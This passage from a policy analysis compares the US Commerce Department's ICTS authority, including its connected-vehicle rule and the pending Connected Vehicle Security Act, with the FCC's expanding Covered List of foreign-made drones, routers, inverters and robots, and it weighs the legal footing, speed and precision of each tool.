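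The rule may also be legally vulnerable because IEEPA does not let the president restrict imports or exports of "information or informational materials". Commerce reads this exception as protecting only expressive works, such as films and publications, not the data that runs a car. One commenter warned that the rule could go beyond IEEPA's purpose and lead to lawsuits. Commerce's reading fits the statute's examples, which include posters, photographs and artworks, but a court could read "information" more broadly.

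When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he ordered Commerce to review the rule and consider expanding controls on ICTS transactions, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. His administration kept the rule.

### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

Some members of Congress want to replace this discretionary system with a stricter statutory ban. Senators Bernardo Moreno (R-Ohio) and Elissa Slotkin (D-Michigan) sponsored the Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026. Representatives John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell lead the House version, H.R. 8730.

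The bill would go further than the rule in several ways. The comparison below uses the latest House text, as described in EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026).

| | Commerce's 2025 rule | House text, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China and Russia | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Carmakers with adversary links | Cannot sell connected cars without authorization | Ban covers manufacturing and importing as well as selling |
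| Hardware | Connectivity parts | Connectivity parts and some electronics in electric-car batteries |
| Highest civil penalty | $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | $1.5 million or five times the transaction's value, whichever is greater |
| Duration | While the rule and the national emergency stay in force | 15 years, with possible five-year extensions |

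The ban on manufacturing would matter most for the gap in CFIUS's authority. Under the rule, a Chinese carmaker can build its Ohio plant and hope for an authorization later, but the House text would make it illegal even to manufacture the cars there.

The bill would also let Commerce block vehicle technology that threatens economic security as well as national security, according to the summary of the original version in *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Moreno's office. Under the 2019 order, protecting American carmakers from cheaper competitors would not be enough to justify a ban, but the bill's supporters openly argue for such protection. Chinese brands had 14.6% of the European market in September, as Stumpf reported, and Moolenaar wants to prevent the same thing in the United States. American buyers would lose access to cheaper cars as a result.

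The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on July 22, but its chairman, Ted Cruz, objected to a provision that would bar companies with more than 15% Chinese ownership from selling cars. Chinese investors hold nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz, which has plants in Alabama and South Carolina, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026). Cruz offered and then withdrew an amendment to replace the fixed limit with a multifactor test from CFIUS. He supported the bill in committee but warned that it would not pass the full Senate with the 15% limit. Moreno replied that the bill was not aimed at Mercedes, that the provision would not take effect until 2030 and that companies could apply for waivers.

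A fixed limit is easier for companies to understand than a judgment about control, and harder to get around with informal arrangements. But it treats a passive investment like a controlling one. Cruz's amendment would have moved the bill closer to the existing rule, which uses a control test much like CFIUS's.

The committee also argued about hardware. As introduced, the bill covered certain battery electronics, airbags and seatbelts, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime*. Senator Tammy Duckworth proposed an amendment to restore Commerce's narrower definition. Cruz backed it, arguing that the bill would push carmakers toward General Motors batteries that cost about $5,000 more per vehicle, and that restricting batteries' wireless communications would be enough for security. The committee rejected the amendment 19 to 9. The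 Congressional Budget Office could not determine what the Senate version would cost businesses.

On December 2, the bill's House and Senate sponsors announced an agreement that Slotkin called a deal in principle, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The United Auto Workers, the Teamsters and the car-parts suppliers' association MEMA support the bill, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026). The agreement includes restrictions on foreign ownership, but press accounts don't give a percentage, so it is unclear whether the 15% limit survived.

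As of December 4, 2026, neither chamber had passed the bill. The House had listed it for possible consideration in the week of December 7, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Moreno expected the Senate to take it up soon afterward, according to Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026). Trump, who has invited the same carmakers to build in America, would then need to sign it.

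## Unfinished reviews and the shift to the FCC

Connected vehicles were one of 16 technology areas that the ICTS office chose in 2024 as priorities for regulation. Commerce has not written a rule for any of the other 15. Meanwhile the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, has barred new foreign-made models of drones, home routers, power inverters and mobile robots from the American market. Commerce had planned to regulate some of these products itself.

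### What Commerce started and left unfinished

The 16 areas included mobile network hardware, energy storage, robotics, semiconductors and advanced cloud services. The office worked with the government's cybersecurity agency to identify some of them, which were parts of communications networks with inherent weaknesses and no mature security standards (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS) 2024 Technology Prioritization*). Others came from government lists of emerging technologies, and the rest from presidential orders or Commerce's own instructions (Sherman, 2026, *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*).

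The drone review got furthest. In January 2025 Commerce asked for comments on restricting the onboard computers, flight controls, communications and software of drones tied to China or Russia. It sent a proposal to the White House on October 8 and withdrew it on January 8, 2026. An official told Reuters that the withdrawal appeared to be part of an effort to freeze actions against China before a planned meeting between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. The FCC had barred new foreign drone models a few weeks earlier, so those remained blocked, but a Commerce rule could also have covered models already on sale.

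Commerce's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 also listed rules on networking devices and on networking equipment in data centers, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026). Neither appeared. In February 2026 Reuters reported, in a story reprinted as The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*, that the administration had shelved several measures:

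- a ban on sales of routers made by TP-Link
- a ban on China Telecom's US operations, and another on the US internet businesses of China Unicom and China Mobile
- restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to US data centers
- a ban on sales of Chinese electric trucks and buses

The anonymous sources linked the pause to the trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in October 2025. Commerce replied that it was actively using its powers against foreign technology risks.

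TP-Link is a California company that split from a Chinese firm in 2024. It denies being under foreign control and points to its American-managed software and American-hosted data. In 2025 it proposed ways to address the security concerns to Commerce, and two of the sources thought the proposals could lead to a measure milder than a ban. Commerce has not published findings against the company, so outsiders can't compare the evidence with TP-Link's defense as they can, at least in part, for Kaspersky.

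Commerce gave notice in the fall of 2024 that it intended to regulate cloud computing and data center products, but it seems to have gone no further. Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026) found that the ICTS office had imposed no new restrictions under the second Trump administration as of August 21.

Commerce also hasn't used the power against an AI product as such, although its 2024 rule names artificial intelligence and Sherman thinks the program could cover AI models. The vehicle rule's ban on Chinese and Russian automated driving software comes closest.

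The Commerce Department seems to have issued no new ICTS restrictions between August and early December 2026. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a major rule in November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but that rule changed export controls to limit foreign companies' use of American chips, whereas the ICTS power limits Americans' use of foreign technology. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

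### Why the ICTS office went quiet

In January 2026 the administration pushed out Elizabeth Cannon, the ICTS office's executive director, whose staff had written the vehicle rule. She resigned but would otherwise have been reassigned, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Air Freight News (*Trump administration pushes out official*). The bureau said the staffing changes would strengthen the office. Democrats in Congress were unconvinced. Dingell (2026), the Michigan representative who later co-led the House vehicle bill, asked Commerce to explain the removals, and Senators Mark Warner and Elizabeth Warren sent their own letter on February 12 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Warren Press Commerce Secretary Lutnick on Reportedly Pushing Out Key Officials*, 2026).

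Cannon gave her own account in The Wire China's *Liz Cannon on How the U.S. Government Considers Chinese Tech*. She was a career official, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, wanted a political appointee in the post. He offered her another senior job, which she declined. She would have preferred a more aggressive approach to China but described her disagreement with Kessler as respectful. Reuters reported that her replacement was Katelyn Christ, a political appointee who had worked in the office before.

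The trade truce is the best-supported explanation for the office's inactivity. China had agreed to delay export restrictions on rare earths, metals many electronics manufacturers depend on, and new American restrictions could have put that agreement at risk. Two of Reuters' sources said that after the truce, managers told the office's staff to "focus on Iran and Russia". But the truce can't fully explain the inactivity, because the same report said Kessler had delayed the measures for much of 2025, citing the need for support from the White House and the commerce secretary.

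Cannon also said the bureau had lost a "tremendous number of people", and some lawyers speculated among themselves that the office's careful deliberations were too slow for the administration, Law360 reported. Both could have slowed new rules, but they don't explain why Commerce withdrew a drone proposal it had already sent to the White House.

The program's design made the diplomatic problem worse because Commerce has to name the foreign adversary it is worried about, while the FCC's recent restrictions apply to products from every foreign country. Cannon thought this difference was a large part of the FCC's appeal. The FCC's approach did not placate Beijing for long. When the FCC listed inverters and robots in July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry called the move discriminatory and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates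 against Chinese products* (2026).

### How the Covered List works

Most electronic devices emit radio energy, on purpose or as a by-product of their circuits, and most of those need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC also keeps a Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable national security risk. It cannot authorize a device on that list, so a listing keeps new models off the market.

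Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC can add to the list only after receiving a finding from an interagency body with national security expertise, a national security agency, Congress in a defense authorization act, or Commerce under the 2019 order. Once it receives one, its role is "non-discretionary", according to the law firm Steptoe. Commerce's findings can lead to an FCC listing, and in May 2025 the FCC asked for comments on using the connected-vehicle findings this way. For the four recent product categories, the White House instead convened an interagency body.

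Until December 2025, the FCC's list named 12 companies and other entities, all linked to China or Russia. The FCC then started listing whole categories of products based on where they were made.

Congress had required the FCC to list the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel by December 23, 2025, unless a security agency cleared them. On December 22, the FCC went much further and listed all foreign-produced drones and their critical components, including motors, batteries, cameras and associated software. DJI and Autel drones would remain covered even if built in America (Wiley, *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action*, 2025). On January 7, 2026, the FCC exempted, until January 1, 2027, drones that were on a Defense Department cleared list or met a domestic-content test (Inman, LeBeau and colleagues, *FCC Exempts Certain Drones from Covered List*, 2026).

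**Consumer routers, March 23, 2026.** This entry covers routers intended for homes and small offices. "Production" includes design and development as well as assembly, so moving only the last stage of manufacturing may not avoid it. TP-Link, which Commerce had considered banning, now plans to assemble routers in Mississippi, possibly from early 2027 (Holt 2026, *TP-Link moves to assemble routers in the US following an import ban*). It may still need an exemption if it designs them abroad.

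**Power inverters and advanced robots, July 28, 2026.** Inverters convert electricity between direct and alternating current, for example to feed solar power into the grid. The FCC feared that someone could use their remote connections to disrupt the grid. The robot entry covers mobile machines, including humanoid and four-legged robots, that weigh over 4.4 pounds and have sensors, a network connection and control software. Surgical robots and many fixed industrial ones are exempt. According to Allen, Egan and colleagues in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, a product counts as American only if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of its component costs.

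### How the two tools differ

| | Commerce's ICTS power | FCC's product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commerce finds an adversary link and an undue or unacceptable risk | Another security body finds an unacceptable risk, and the FCC must list the product |
| Speed | Nearly three years for Kaspersky; about four months from proposed to final vehicle rule | Usually one business day after the finding |
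| Products | Hardware, software and services, including cloud services | Devices that need FCC authorization |
| Country of origin | Suppliers tied to a named adversary | Any foreign country |
| Models already approved | Commerce can stop sales and updates | Sales can continue unless the FCC takes a further step |
| Exemptions | Agreed conditions, or authorizations under a class rule | Conditional approvals from Defense or, except for robots, Homeland Security |

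A conditional approval for a router lasts up to 18 months. The applicant must disclose its owners and suppliers and submit a plan to move manufacturing to the United States. The Defense Department granted 17 of these approvals in about three months, according to Allen and colleagues. The FCC's process is partly industrial policy, because even a low-risk router maker from an allied country must promise to manufacture in the United States. Commerce's conditions, by contrast, are meant to reduce the danger from a particular supplier.

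Models approved before a listing can usually stay on sale, and owners can keep using them, so a lot of older equipment remains on the market. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, complained that equipment from Huawei and other listed companies remained eligible for use because it had been authorized earlier. The FCC has also issued waivers for software updates so that owners can keep their devices patched.

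The FCC has begun to close that gap. In October 2025 it adopted a procedure for stopping imports and sales of models it had already approved, and in June 2026 it applied the procedure to equipment added to its Covered List in 2024 or earlier. It has proposed doing the same for certain drones. Since October 13, 2026, it has also refused to authorize some products that contain chips or other "logic-bearing" parts from companies named on the list, and it soon blocked two products because they contained parts from a Huawei subsidiary, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

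The FCC has much less power over software and cloud services. It can restrict software that comes with a listed device, such as a drone's flight software, but nobody needs FCC authorization to sell an antivirus subscription, a cloud account or access to an AI model. The FCC can put a service on the Covered List, but this mainly bars spending federal telecom subsidies on it and some uses of it in FCC-licensed networks. The FCC listed Kaspersky in March 2022, but American households could legally buy the company's software until Commerce banned it more than two years later.

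The FCC has more power over services that telecom carriers provide. It has proposed barring US carriers from connecting their networks to those of listed companies, and barring some listed companies from operating data centers in the United States. The three Chinese carriers whose bans Commerce shelved are already on the list, so this proposal could achieve part of what Commerce had planned. It would not cover a Chinese software company that rents servers from an American company. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in August 2026 that the threats from Chinese telecom companies "cannot be stopped by FCC rulemaking alone", according to Law360.

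### Commerce's legal footing

Commerce's power depends on a national emergency that lapses each year unless the president renews it. A president could therefore let the whole program lapse, perhaps as part of a trade deal, without a vote in Congress.

The courts have not tested the ICTS procedure, but they have blocked two related orders. In August 2020 Trump used the emergency declared in the 2019 order to restrict the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. A federal judge in California blocked the WeChat restrictions that September, finding serious questions about whether the restrictions violated users' freedom of speech. Judges in Pennsylvania and Washington, D.C., blocked the TikTok restrictions because IEEPA's exception for informational materials probably barred them. The Washington judge also relied on an exception for personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

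President Joe Biden revoked both orders in June 2021 and told Commerce to evaluate such apps under the 2019 order. The appeals courts therefore never settled how far IEEPA's exceptions extend. The exceptions are unlikely to protect a router or an inverter, but they are a serious obstacle to banning an app that people use to publish and talk. A Chinese chatbot could raise a similar problem, because its main product is text. Congress avoided the problem with TikTok by passing a separate law in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025.

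The Supreme Court's more recent decision on IEEPA, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, probably does not threaten Commerce's power. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president cannot use IEEPA to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the word "regulate", but the Court held that this did not include a power to tax imports. Commerce can rely on clearer language, because IEEPA expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" transactions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in dissent that the ruling let the president block imports completely but not charge even a small tariff on them.

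A company challenging a very broad Commerce rule could still borrow an argument from three of the six justices in the case's majority, who also reasoned that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates powers of great economic importance. The argument would be weaker against a ban than it was against tariffs, because the act explicitly grants the power to prohibit.

### How far the FCC's authority extends

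The FCC's statute needs no annual renewal, but the agency may be stretching it. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act covers communications equipment, which it defines as equipment essential to providing advanced communications service. A solar inverter fits that definition much less naturally than a router does. The robot entry applies only to machines that can connect at 200 kilobits per second or more, apparently to fit robots into the statute, since the FCC's rules use that speed to define advanced service.

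The act also refers to equipment "produced or provided by any entity", as quoted in *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026). A challenger could argue that Congress expected the FCC to list particular suppliers, not everything made outside the United States. The FCC could answer that "any entity" includes every foreign producer, and that the law requires it to implement the security agencies' findings. I think the definition of communications equipment is the bigger problem for the FCC, at least for inverters.

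A court may take a long time to reach these questions. The FCC's public safety bureau makes the listings, and the FCC has argued that companies must ask the full commission to review a listing before they can sue. Opponents of the drone listing have filed such a request. *Protecting against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, opposed it, citing the dangers of DJI and Autel.

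A case about existing authorizations is further along. In October 2026 the Chinese camera maker Hikvision argued before the federal appeals court in Washington that the FCC cannot revoke them on national security grounds. The judges did not seem persuaded, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. A win for the FCC would help it remove older models, but the case may not settle whether the FCC can list every foreign-made inverter, because it concerns a single named company that makes cameras.

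### Speed or precision

The best argument for the FCC's speed is that foreign technology is hard to remove once people depend on it. Sherman points out that many American telecom companies, especially rural ones, were still using Huawei and ZTE equipment years into a government program to remove it. The FCC can block new models within days of a security finding, leave existing ones on sale, and grant exemptions later. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*).

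Companies have to live with the FCC's mistakes until it corrects them. The FCC first listed almost every foreign-made inverter with a remote connection. It narrowed the entry 23 days later to inverters designed to work with the power grid, because the others generally pose no risk to the grid (Casper, 2026, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*). FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez, a Democrat, said American companies were worried about the "haphazard and chaotic" rollout. Commerce, by contrast, heard businesses' objections to its connected-vehicle list and narrowed it before the rule took effect.

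The August change to the inverter entry also exempted foreign-produced inverters that qualify for a federal manufacturing tax credit. The FCC (2026) quoted the administration's reasoning that Congress and Trump had meant such inverters to count as domestic. That may be sensible trade policy, but an inverter's eligibility for a tax credit is little indication of whether someone could hack it.

The FCC's approach also restricts suppliers from friendly countries. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, estimated that the FCC's 2026 actions would cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts its proposed rules. In an article on Project DISCO, the group argued that equipment made in a close ally does not pose the same security concerns, and that a more targeted approach would cost a fraction as much. The group has an interest in a high estimate, but its criticism is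 reasonable, and Commerce's adversary test is more targeted than the FCC's approach.

But Commerce's method works only if the department finishes its rules. Commerce asked for comments on drones almost a year before the FCC acted, but issued no restriction. The FCC may also act first on data center equipment. Commerce shelved its plan for Chinese data center equipment, and the FCC is now considering a listing for optical transceivers, the parts that send data through fiber-optic cables, according to a Reuters report cited by Goel and colleagues.
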